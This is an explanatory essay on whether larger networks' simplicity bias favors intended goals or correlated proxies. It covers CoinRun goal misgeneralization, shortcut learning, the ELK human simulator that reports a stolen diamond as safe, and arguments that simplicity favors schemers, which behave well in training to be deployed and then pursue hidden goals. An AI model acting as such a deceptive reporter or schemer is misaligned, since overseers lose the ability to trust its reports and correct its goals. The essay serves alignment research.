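# Whether larger networks' simplicity bias favors intended goals or correlated proxies

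## Intended goals, proxies and what "simple" means for a network

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine-learning system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. It can happen even when the designers reward exactly the right thing, because a different goal, called a proxy, can earn about the same reward during training, and the system can learn to pursue the proxy instead. Researchers disagree about whether larger neural networks should suffer from this more or less. Much of the disagreement is about simplicity bias, the tendency of training to produce simple functions when many functions fit the data. Some researchers expect larger networks and longer training to favor simpler, more general solutions, including the intended goal. Others argue that the proxy is often simpler than the intended goal.

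### The CoinRun agents

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a platform game in Procgen, a benchmark of arcade-style games with program-generated levels. The player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin, which is always at the far right in the ordinary game. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to increase the reward the agent collects. After training on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, the agents reliably reached the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to a random but reachable spot in each level. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level, and they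 picked it up only by accident.

Getting the coin was the intended goal, meaning what the designers want the trained system to pursue. Running to the far right was a proxy, a different goal that earned about the same reward in training because it was correlated with the intended one. A counterexample is a training case in which the proxy gives the wrong answer. In CoinRun, that would be a level with the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end, but ordinary CoinRun has no such levels. This is called perfect correlation, and it means that rewards in training never distinguish an agent that runs right from one that seeks the coin.

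Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the failure its present name in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They define it as a case where a system in a new situation still has the capabilities it would need to reach the intended goal, but its behavior fits some other goal. One of their agents had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, despite repeated penalties, which is goal misgeneralization. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is an ordinary loss of capability.

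Neither paper assumes that the network explicitly represents a goal. In both, a system has a goal if describing it that way helps predict its behavior, and more than one description may fit. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues separately examined the CoinRun agent's actor, which picks the moves, and its critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall that ends each level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them, which suggests that the proxy is "reach the wall". The actor's behavior fits "move right" better, because when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor kept running through it all 114 times it got there.

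Classifiers show the same pattern, though they are not agents. A network that has seen cows only in Alpine pastures will typically fail to recognize a cow on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a strategy a shortcut if it succeeds on familiar data but typically fails when circumstances change slightly. Shortcuts in classifiers correspond to proxies in agents.

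Counterexamples help, but the share needed varies between games. Koch and colleagues retrained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the time, and the agents skipped the coin less often as that share rose. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) took this to show that 2 percent was enough. They also tested three maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner. In another, the agent had to open chests with keys, and the proxy was to hoard keys. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, both agents kept pursuing the proxy until counterexamples made up around 10 percent of the mix. In the third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1 percent was enough.

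The same paper has a theorem that explains why a few counterexamples may not be enough to rule out an agent that pursues the proxy. Suppose the maximum reward on any level is 1 and a share α of the training levels are counterexamples. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each counterexample, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops within some margin ε of the best possible score. If α ≤ ε, this agent falls within the margin and passes for a successful result. The theorem shows only that training could produce such an agent, and whether it does depends on something other than the reward.

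### Many solutions, one training run

A network is overparameterized when it has more than enough parameters to fit every training example, as most modern networks do. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. Popular networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did badly on new images. With the true labels, the same networks fitted the training images and did well on new ones. Memorizing the true labels would have fitted the training data just as well, so fit to the data cannot explain why the networks found a solution that works on new images.

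Inductive bias is whatever makes a training method choose one solution among several that fit the data equally well. It can come from the network's architecture, an explicit penalty, or the training procedure. For instance, in linear regression with at least as many input features as examples, many solutions fit exactly. Zhang and colleagues proved that the usual training procedure ends at the one with the smallest weights, even without an explicit penalty on large weights. Chance also plays a part. Shah and colleagues point out that two settings of the weights can both do well in training but behave differently afterwards, and that the random starting weights help determine which one training produces.

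Simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward functions that are simple under some stated measure. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates it with a polynomial with many terms, $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$. The fitting error includes an added penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$, which weights the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. If the data fall on a straight line, countless wiggly curves also pass through every point, but they need large high-order coefficients and so incur a larger penalty. The fit therefore favors the line, though the model can still learn a wiggly curve when the data follow one.

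It can be hard to tell in advance which goal an inductive bias will favor. It isn't obvious, for example, whether "yellow" or "gem-shaped" is the simpler thing to pursue, and two experiments gave opposite results. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star, choosing color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given color and shape, and found that the agents later tended to favor objects that shared its shape over objects that shared its color. These preferences were consistent enough that scores fitted to some pairs of objects predicted the favored object in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. They also depended on training history, since a preference learned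 in a first stage persisted after a second stage with a different target.

In a case like CoinRun, an agent could learn a memorizing solution, a proxy rule or the intended rule, and arguments about simplicity go wrong when they don't distinguish the three. A memorizing solution stores the training answers case by case, such as a fixed sequence of moves for each level. A proxy rule and the intended rule both work on levels the agent has never seen, as long as the coin stays where it was in training.

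| Solution | Training levels | New levels, coin at the right | New levels, coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing: stored moves for each level | gets the coin | fails | fails |
| Proxy: run to the far right | gets the coin | gets the coin | runs past it |
| Intended: go to the coin | gets the coin | gets the coin | gets the coin |

The usual machine learning test, on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, can expose a network that has memorized its answers but not one that has learned a proxy. The classical theory of generalization has the same limit because it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Koch and colleagues found a similar problem with a method meant to distinguish goal-directed behavior from mere reaction. They computed how probable it was that a goal-seeker had produced each of several example paths on a 20-by-20 grid.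 Paths to the target's former and actual locations both scored 0.9999, while a memorized route scored 0.07. So evidence that a network has stopped memorizing, including evidence of grokking (a late switch from memorizing to a rule that works on new data), doesn't show whether it has learned the intended rule.

### Four measures of simplicity

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a solution. Its ideal version, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution in a fixed programming language. Nobody can compute that in general, but the size of a compressed model file gives an upper limit. Wilson uses it in a bound on the error rate $R$ that a solution $h$ will have on new cases, given its training error $\hat R$, its description length $K$ and the number of examples $n$:

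$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For example, a 1,000-bit rule that makes no mistakes on 100,000 examples will, with 95 percent confidence, err on at most about 6 percent of new ones. A lookup table that spends 10 bits on each example takes a million bits, which makes the right-hand side about 1.9, so the bound guarantees nothing. This is a good reason to expect rules to generalize better than memorizing, but it does not favor "get the coin" over "run right". The bound only covers new cases from the same source as the old ones, and on those "run right" makes no more mistakes than "get the coin".

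Another measure of simplicity is the size of the weights needed to produce a given output. Suppose a linear model must output 10 at the end of each level, where it receives a coin signal of strength 1 and a wall signal of strength 3. Using the coin alone takes a weight of 10, or 100 when squared. Using the wall alone takes a weight of 3.33, or about 11 when squared. The fit with the smallest sum of squared weights puts a weight of 1 on the coin and 3 on the wall, for a sum of 10, and the wall then supplies nine tenths of the output. The wall signal is more efficient because it produces more output for the same size of weights. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, pushes a network toward efficient solutions.

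Many weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. A function's share of weight space is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites work by Pérez and colleagues in which this probability varied by orders of magnitude and fell roughly exponentially as the function's description grew longer. The volume hypothesis is that, among all weights that fit the training data, those that do well on new data occupy most of the volume. Earlier tests disagreed. In one, drawing random weights until they fit a training set of at most 32 examples gave worse results than ordinary training. Another, with much more data, supported the hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues tested small networks on 30, 300 and 600 examples and found that the advantage of ordinary training generally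 shrank as the data grew. Their networks had at most about 152,000 weights, so it is unclear how far this result extends to large ones.

The number of examples needed to learn a rule is the measure closest to what an experimenter can observe. It is linked to the others, since in Wilson's bound a solution with twice the description length needs about twice the examples for the same guarantee. Where two goals compete, the useful measure is how many counterexamples it takes before the trained system drops the proxy. The thresholds of 1, 2 and 10 percent above are rough estimates of this, but they also depend on the training method. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the fixed mix of levels with methods that find levels where the agent falls well short of the best possible score, the corner-cheese agents learned the intended goal with only 1 percent counterexamples in the underlying mix.

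These measures can rank the same two goals differently. The family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ looks simple because it has only one adjustable number, but as Sterkenburg and colleagues note, its capacity, in the technical sense, is infinite, so classical theory offers no guarantee for any finite number of examples. In the linear example, making the coin signal stronger than the wall signal reverses which goal needs smaller weights, though neither goal's description changes. Description length also depends on the encoding. In a language built from movements, "run right" is short, while a language that already has a word for coins makes "get the coin" about as short.

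Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude from this that the classical theorems reward simple classes of models, that no theorem they know of robustly ties a single model's simplicity to good generalization, and that calling a model simple can present a substantive assumption as a familiar principle. Wilson is far more confident and considers a flexible network with a preference for simple solutions provably useful. Their views are closer than they sound, because Wilson's bound holds for any set of preferences and only becomes loose when the preferences suit the solution badly. There is a more basic problem with goals, because a proxy can satisfy the bound perfectly and still be the wrong goal. Pakman and colleagues observe that what counts as generalizing well depends on cases outside the training set. In CoinRun, it depends on where someone puts the coin.

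The question is whether making a network larger or training it for longer shifts its preference toward the intended goal or toward the proxy when both fit the training data.

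## The case that size and longer training favor the intended goal

The optimistic view is that greater size and longer training both push a network toward the intended goal. The argument has four premises:

1. Larger networks prefer simple functions more strongly than smaller ones do.
2. Longer training replaces memorized answers with general rules.
3. The intended goal is the one compact rule behind the rewards. A proxy gives wrong answers wherever training is varied, so a network that pursues it must also store exceptions.
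4. A large network already represents the concepts that the intended goal refers to, so the goal itself takes little more to specify.

If all four premises hold, a large network that trains for long enough should end up with the intended goal, because no simpler rule earns all the reward. But the premises come from different people, and none of the writers discussed below defends the whole argument.

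### Larger networks and simpler functions

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks' preference for simplicity grows with size. A larger network can fit its data in more ways, some of them needlessly complicated, but in their account its stronger bias toward simple fits leads it to the simplest one. Weight decay can add to this bias, but they think the bias exists without any explicit penalty.

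Huh and colleagues propose this to help explain why different networks increasingly represent data alike. They measured the similarity of two networks by finding each data item's nearest neighbors in each network and counting how many neighbors the two had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks resembled each other more. Language models that predicted text better also resembled vision models more, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as already overwhelming, but notes that different similarity measures give inconsistent results.

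None of this evidence measures simplicity. Huh and colleagues offer two other explanations for the convergence: training on more tasks leaves fewer workable solutions, and larger networks come closer to whatever representation is best. Either could produce convergence without any change in the preference for simplicity. Agreement between networks is also little evidence about their goals, since a hundred CoinRun agents could agree perfectly and all run past the coin. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that, without a stricter test of what a representation is about, a spurious correlation could be mistaken for a genuine representation under the hypothesis.

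The weaker claim, that networks of any size have some simplicity bias, is more common. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) treats the bias as an inherent property of modern deep learning. It also describes a way to amplify the bias by training each generation of a network on the previous generation's outputs, so factors other than size may also affect its strength.

### Longer training and general rules

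The premise about longer training draws mostly on grokking. According to *Deep learning as program synthesis*, many researchers at leading laboratories see deep learning as a search for simple programs that explain the data. The essay's first example is a small network that learns addition modulo 113 (sums wrap around to 0 after 112) from about 30 percent of the possible pairs. Storing the answers to those roughly 3,800 sums would take about 26,000 bits. With more training, the network switches to a compact method based on angles, which also works on the other pairs. The essay adds that such examples don't establish a consistent bias toward simplicity.

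*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* gives a reason to doubt that training always makes this kind of switch. Once a network has a strategy that works reasonably well, refining it is easier than replacing it, even if the replacement would be simpler. An agent that already runs right would then tend to learn fixes for the levels where running right fails. Brown and Young's agents kept their early preferences through a second stage of training, which is consistent with this account.

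### When a proxy needs exceptions

Huh and colleagues come closest to defending the third premise in print. They argue that fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few, because each task and each training example rules some out. By the same reasoning, a proxy that works on one task should fail on some of the others. They limit the argument to systems that must do well on many tasks, and accept that a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts. The argument therefore fits CoinRun agents poorly, since they learn one task in one kind of level.

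An example with invented numbers shows how exceptions can make the proxy the longer rule. Suppose an agent trains on 100,000 CoinRun levels. "Run right" takes 100 bits to specify, and "go to the coin" takes 1,000, because it also has to say what a coin looks like. In $k$ of the levels, the designers put the coin at one of 16 places, chosen at random. An agent that runs right can still collect every coin if it stores these levels as exceptions. Each exception needs 17 bits to identify the level, since $2^{17}$ is 131,072, and 4 bits for the place, which makes 21 in all:

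$$K_{\text{proxy}} = 100 + 21k, \qquad K_{\text{intended}} = 1000$$

The proxy is still shorter than the intended rule with 42 exceptions, at 982 bits, but longer with 43, at 1,003 bits. If the designers move the coin in 2 percent of the levels, the proxy has 2,000 exceptions and takes 42,100 bits. Listing the exceptions more compactly would cut this roughly in half, but the intended rule would still be far shorter.

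This only works if the exceptions vary in ways that no short addition to the proxy rule can capture. Suppose that in every exception the designers moved the coin to the left-hand end. Then "run right, and if there is no coin there, run back" would cover all 2,000 levels with perhaps 50 extra bits, and the agent would still miss a coin on a ledge in the middle.

The network also has to gain enough from getting the exceptions right. A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues implies that training may produce an agent that always runs to the right if the coin rarely moves. In the example, the 43 exceptions are only 0.043 percent of the levels, far below the roughly 10 percent that their corner-seeking mouse agents needed. The comparison is loose because the bit counts are invented, but it suggests that networks often keep a rule that rarely fails, even when a count of bits would favor switching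 to the intended one.

### Natural abstractions

Most of the 1,000 bits for "go to the coin" specify what a coin is. In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth (2020) gives a reason to expect that a network trained for prediction will already have concepts like this. He calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarizes all the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. A distant observer can't detect the exact positions of a tree's molecules, because noise in the air between the tree and the observer drowns out the signal. The concept "tree" leaves out those positions and keeps what is useful for prediction. Many different networks have a simple internal signal for trees, such as one neuron or one direction in their activity, which suggests to Wentworth that the concept reflects the world more than the particular network.

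Wentworth's explanation depends on limited capacity. A simulation of every molecule in a forest could predict just as well with no simple signal for trees, but real networks can't carry that much information, so they need abstractions that summarize it. This conflicts with the idea that more size always helps, because a large enough system could do without abstractions, though Wentworth thinks no real system will come near that size any time soon.

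Natural abstractions shorten the description of the intended goal relative to what the network has already learned. If the network in the example already had a concept of a coin, "go to the coin" might take 150 bits instead of 1,000. The proxy, "run right", would still be shorter with no exceptions, at 100 bits, but longer with only 3 exceptions, at 163 bits. A comment on Wentworth's essay likewise says that knowledge from unsupervised learning can reduce the number of labeled examples needed to learn human values, but not to zero.

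Another comment suggests that naturalness could settle which goal a network learns, even without counterexamples. If someone points at two power outlets, a listener who doesn't share their language will assume they mean power outlets, not places to avoid touching with a screwdriver, although both descriptions fit. This helps only when the intended goal is the more natural candidate. In CoinRun, the end of the level seems about as natural a target as the coin.

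Wentworth extended the argument from trees to human values, with much less confidence. He gave about a 70 percent chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple internal representation of human values. If they do, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that later training on human feedback leads the system to use it. Together these estimates give about a 10 percent chance in the short term, and he guessed half that in the long term. He later said he was fairly confident only that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less sure about values themselves, which vary more between cultures.

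David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, adds that pretraining should give a model an understanding of its designers' goal before it develops long-term goals of its own. Other arguments for optimism don't depend on the intended goal being simple. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, expect it to be easier to train a model to pursue prediction than other goals because prediction is a simple objective, but they don't claim that what people want is equally simple. Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, argues from their behavior that current language models already seem well-intentioned.

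### From general to intended

The premises about size and longer training explain why a network would prefer a rule to a list of memorized answers, but not why that rule would be the intended one. The argument depends most on this second step.

A simple model makes the gap clearer. Suppose that each extra bit in a rule's description makes training less likely to produce it by a factor of $2^\beta$. This resembles the roughly exponential fall that Valle-Pérez and colleagues found for functions drawn at random. The odds of getting the proxy instead of the intended rule are then

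$$\frac{P(\text{proxy})}{P(\text{intended})} = 2^{\,\beta\,(K_{\text{intended}} - K_{\text{proxy}})}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the simplicity bias, which is greater in larger networks if the premise about size is true. A larger $\beta$ makes the shorter rule more likely, whichever rule that is. In the example with no counterexamples, the proxy is 900 bits shorter, so a larger network would be even more likely to run to the right. With 2,000 counterexamples, the intended rule is 41,100 bits shorter, so a larger network would be more likely to go for the coin. If the first premise is true and the third is false, scaling up makes goal misgeneralization worse.

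Longer training has a similar limit. "Run right" is already a general rule, so an agent that has learned it has no memorized answers left to replace. Huh and colleagues similarly expect larger models to reflect the social biases in their data more accurately, but not to remove them. In ordinary CoinRun, the data's bias is that the coin is always on the right.

Counterexamples to a proxy also have to be rewarded correctly. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Paul Christiano imagines training an AI to answer questions, but only on ones that people can answer reliably. The designers want it to report honestly what it knows, which he calls the intended policy. It could instead learn to predict what a person would say, which does just as well on questions that people answer correctly. The hope is that honesty is natural to learn because there is some simple way to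 translate the AI's knowledge into words. From seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano has the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expect to find some way to get smart enough models to generalize as intended.

Christiano gives two reasons why this could fail. First, people make predictable mistakes. Suppose the training set has 10,000 questions and the human answers to 100 of them are wrong in predictable ways. A model that predicts people matches all 10,000 answers with no exceptions. An honest model fails to match the 100 mistakes unless it stores them, and just identifying them one by one takes 14 bits each, or 1,400 in total. This reverses the third premise, because the intended goal now needs the patches. Second, an AI may already need to predict people for its main task. It could then reuse that ability to answer questions, while honest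 reporting might need new machinery to turn its knowledge into language. The proxy would then get the saving from existing concepts that the fourth premise assigns to the intended goal.

Wentworth sees the same problem, since any data about what people want is only a proxy for what they value. He hopes the data will be good enough for the system to do well by using its model of human values, but too noisy for it to work out how people produced the data. He adds that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

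Researchers can test most of the argument directly. To see whether the preference for simplicity grows with size, they can train networks of different sizes on the same data and compare the complexity of the learned functions. To see the effect of longer training, they can keep training an agent after it performs well and check at intervals what it does when the coin moves. They can also look for a concept inside a pretrained network and count how many labeled examples it takes to build a goal on it. They can test the claim about exceptions in games, where the designers know the intended goal and can add as many counterexamples as they like. Testing that claim for honesty is much harder, because the most informative questions are those where an honest answer differs from what a person would say, and people may be unable to tell which answer is correct.

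## The case that the proxy is usually the simpler goal

In ordinary CoinRun, an agent can collect every coin by running to the right-hand end, without needing any notion of a coin. Some researchers think this is typical. They argue that a proxy tends to be simpler than the goal it stands in for, so a preference for simple solutions favors the proxy over the goal the designers intended. The support for this view ranges from experiments on small networks to theoretical arguments about systems far more capable than those tested.

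### Why a proxy may be easier to learn

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022), the published version of the CoinRun paper, argues that goal misgeneralization requires training levels varied enough to teach skills that generalize, and a proxy that later diverges from the intended goal. Almost every realistic task meets both conditions, so Langosco, Koch and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias.

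One reason they expect that bias to favor proxies is that a proxy may use features that are simpler, or that the network picks up more readily for some other reason. In their maze test of color against shape, the agent chose color in 89 percent of 102 trials. Color was apparently the easier feature for this network, though it may not be simpler in any deeper sense.

The second reason is that a proxy may be denser, meaning that the agent gets signs of progress toward it more often. In CoinRun the only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin at the end of the level, while progress to the right shows up at nearly every step. Similarly, in the game with keys and chests, the agent earned points only for opening chests, but the training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it was usually short of keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys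 before opening the remaining chests, although the delay could only lower its score. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who care more about food and love. They also cite Singh and colleagues' finding that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it.

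These are expectations, and none of the experiments separates the effect of simple features from that of dense rewards. The evidence that "move right" was easier to learn in CoinRun is that the agents learned it. Two results do give some indication of how strong the preference for the proxy was. In one maze game, the cheese's position varied within a region around its usual corner, and the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, so the proxy survived some counterexamples. But CoinRun agents that had only ever seen the coin at the right-hand end still missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin had some influence even though nothing in training required it.

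### Networks that used only the simplest feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) found a much more extreme preference in classifiers. This is a different group from the Shah and colleagues who defined goal misgeneralization. They built datasets in which they could say exactly how simple each feature was, measured by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the two classes using that feature alone. If every positive example has a value above zero and every negative example a value below it, one cut is enough. If the two classes lie in five alternating bands, it takes four.

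Each example in the main dataset had 50 features, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. One feature needed a single cut to do this, and the other 49 needed four. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, so that they were no longer related to the labels. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once changed neither the networks' predictions nor their confidence. The same happened with three types of network, and with a network with 2,000 hidden units on data with 249 complex features. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100 percent accuracy on them once the researchers removed the simple one.

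They repeated the test with images. Each of the 50,000 training images joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their answers. Yet one of those networks could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

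Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. When one feature separates the classes with a single cut and another separates them into three bands, standard training puts roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as much weight on the first, where $d$ is the number of inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof covers overparameterized networks too, so extra units alone don't remove the preference.

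The most telling test gave the complex features an advantage, because the simple feature now predicted the label for only 95 percent of examples, while the complex features, with seven bands each, still predicted it perfectly. The researchers trained six networks, with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units, and searched over training settings that included weight decay. Accuracy on new data was between 94.0 and 94.9 percent, about what the simple feature allows, and accuracy again fell to chance when they shuffled that feature.

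The networks reached 98.4 to 99.9 percent accuracy on the training data, which is more than the simple feature can account for. Since they made no use of the complex features, they must have fitted most of the counterexamples one at a time. None of the six networks learned the single rule that would have covered every example. They learned a shortcut with stored exceptions, the kind of solution that a simplicity bias should reject if the optimistic argument is right.

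Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their result extends to ordinary data, and for the bias to favor proxies there, the misleading features would also have to be the simple ones. The bias is also unrelated to what the designers want, so the image networks would have been exactly right if the goal had been to classify digits. Later experiments on agents found a strong but not total preference for the proxy. The corner-seeking mouse agents of Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave up their proxy once training contained enough counterexamples. Shah and colleagues varied network size only a little, but Sagawa and colleagues varied it widely and found that larger networks could do worse on the cases where a shortcut fails.

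### The human simulator and the direct translator

Christiano worried that an AI trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) state this problem precisely and ask which of the two solutions is simpler.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes a video of the room and a proposed plan and forecasts what the camera will show. Some plans could end with the diamond gone and a fake picture in front of the camera, and the forecast for such a plan would look fine. But the predictor must represent the tampering in some way to forecast the fake picture correctly. The designers therefore attach a reporter, an extra network component that reads the predictor's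 internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

Two different reporters would answer those cases perfectly. The direct translator reads what happened to the diamond from the predictor's internal state and puts it in human terms. The human simulator uses only the video and the plan to predict what a person who saw them would believe. The designers want the translator, so the simulator is the proxy. The two agree until someone tampers with the camera well enough to fool a person, and then the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues assume that the training answers contain no mistakes, since any mistake would favor the simulator.

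Once the predictor is large enough, the translator is longer than the simulator, even if it has to answer only one narrow kind of question. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's state. But the simulator's length depends only on the human model, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator's rules can keep getting longer. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid objects, a short rule will count the people. If it represents molecules, the rule must also specify which arrangements of molecules make up a person, and if it represents atoms or fields, the rule gets longer again.

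This argument matters for the effect of scale because it doesn't depend on the strength of the simplicity bias. In the simple model of the odds between proxy and intended rule, a larger network had a larger $\beta$, and the two description lengths stayed fixed. Here a larger predictor raises $K_{\text{intended}}$ and leaves $K_{\text{proxy}}$ unchanged, so even a constant bias would come to favor the proxy. The argument conflicts with Wentworth's view of natural abstractions, under which a predictor of any realistic size has an internal signal for "person" and the counting rule stays short. Christiano and colleagues accept that a predictor that represents the world in terms of low-level physics isn't very realistic. They are more worried that capable networks will reason in messy ways that match no human concepts, and they find it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing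 networks.

Because both reporters give the same answers in training, the designers would have to penalize something other than wrong answers. The report considers several such penalties and finds a way for each to fail. A penalty on complexity fails if the predictor is large enough, for the reason above. A penalty on computing time looks better, because the simulator has to reason through its model of a person for every question, while the translator can reuse the predictor's work. But it fails if the training questions need so little reasoning that the simulator uses little computation while the translator has to search a huge predictor. The report still treats this penalty as one of the more hopeful options, because a well-chosen set of hard questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

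Another idea is to penalize a reporter for reading the late stages of the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor works out last, whereas the translator can stop once the diamond's fate is settled. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that a viewer will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it is. A reporter that answers as soon as it has established either fact will be faster than the translator, and its answer will be wrong if the theft goes ahead.

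The designers could also penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator depends on the internal layout of one particular predictor, but a simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. However, a simulator can check for the predictor it expects and give nonsense answers with any other. This check adds little complexity if the predictor is large but easy to describe, such as a simulation of many atoms that all follow the same laws. Comparing a reporter's answers across many similar cases may catch some inconsistencies, but a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. The Alignment Research Center's later *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Under that reward, a simulator can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations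 that fit the video.

None of this shows that the human simulator would usually be simpler. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they count any possible failure of a penalty against it, however unlikely. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that such a method exists. Some experimental evidence also suggests that translation can be simple. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are just weighted sums of a network's internal activity, usually recovered the right answer from the middle layers even though the model's output was wrong. A translator for those questions can therefore be very simple. But the researchers could check the probes against known answers, which they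 couldn't do for facts that people cannot verify.

### Simplicity and scheming

A proxy such as "run right" stops working once training includes enough counterexamples. A schemer, a system that performs well in training because doing so serves some other goal, would do well on all of them. It might, for example, perform well so that it is deployed and can then pursue that goal freely. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger argues that a preference for simple solutions favors schemers over systems that share their designers' goal.

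Hubinger assumes training so varied that a system must fully understand what its designers want in order to do well. Three kinds of system could pass such training: one with the designers' goal built in, one with the general aim of finding out what the designers want and doing it, and a schemer, which knows what they want and does it only for its own purposes. All three behave identically in training, so which one emerges depends on the inductive bias rather than the data. Hubinger leans slightly toward the view that training reaches the simplest solution whatever route it takes, and cites grokking as evidence.

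He then divides a system's complexity into three parts:

$$K_{\text{total}} = K_{\text{world model}} + K_{\text{planning}} + K_{\text{goal}}$$

All three systems need the same understanding of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ only in the last term. An aligned system must have the designers' goal, or some way of referring to it, and that may be complicated. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well in training. So training can produce the schemer with the simplest goal. Hubinger thinks a preference for fast computation would favor the aligned systems instead, but he doubts a training method with a strong preference for speed could compete.

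Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Simplicity arguments* that schemers probably do have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be very small. He measures a goal's simplicity by the number of network parameters it takes up. If a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1 percent of its parameters to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and it has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. The difference between the goals would be smaller still, because a schemer needs the concept of honesty as much as an honest system does. The two differ only in how many parameters they need to turn a concept they already have into a goal.

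He pictures the model's concepts as entries in a database and a goal as the address of an entry. His full comparison covers the designers' goal, the simplest ordinary proxy, the pursuit of reward for its own sake, and the simplest goal that would lead to scheming, but his example with addresses leaves out the ordinary proxy. The last column gives the number of bits needed to write each address in binary.

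| Goal | Address in Carlsmith's example | Bits for the address |
|---|---|---|
| One of the simplest scheming goals | between 1 and 100 | at most 7 |
| The designers' goal | 12,634 | 14 |
| Reward for the current task | 35,364 | 16 |

The schemer's goal takes the fewest bits to specify, but only by 7 to 9 bits. Even with $2^{50}$ concepts, about a million billion, specifying one takes no more than 50 bits. Carlsmith estimates that, at one parameter per bit, the schemer needs at most around 50 fewer parameters out of a trillion.

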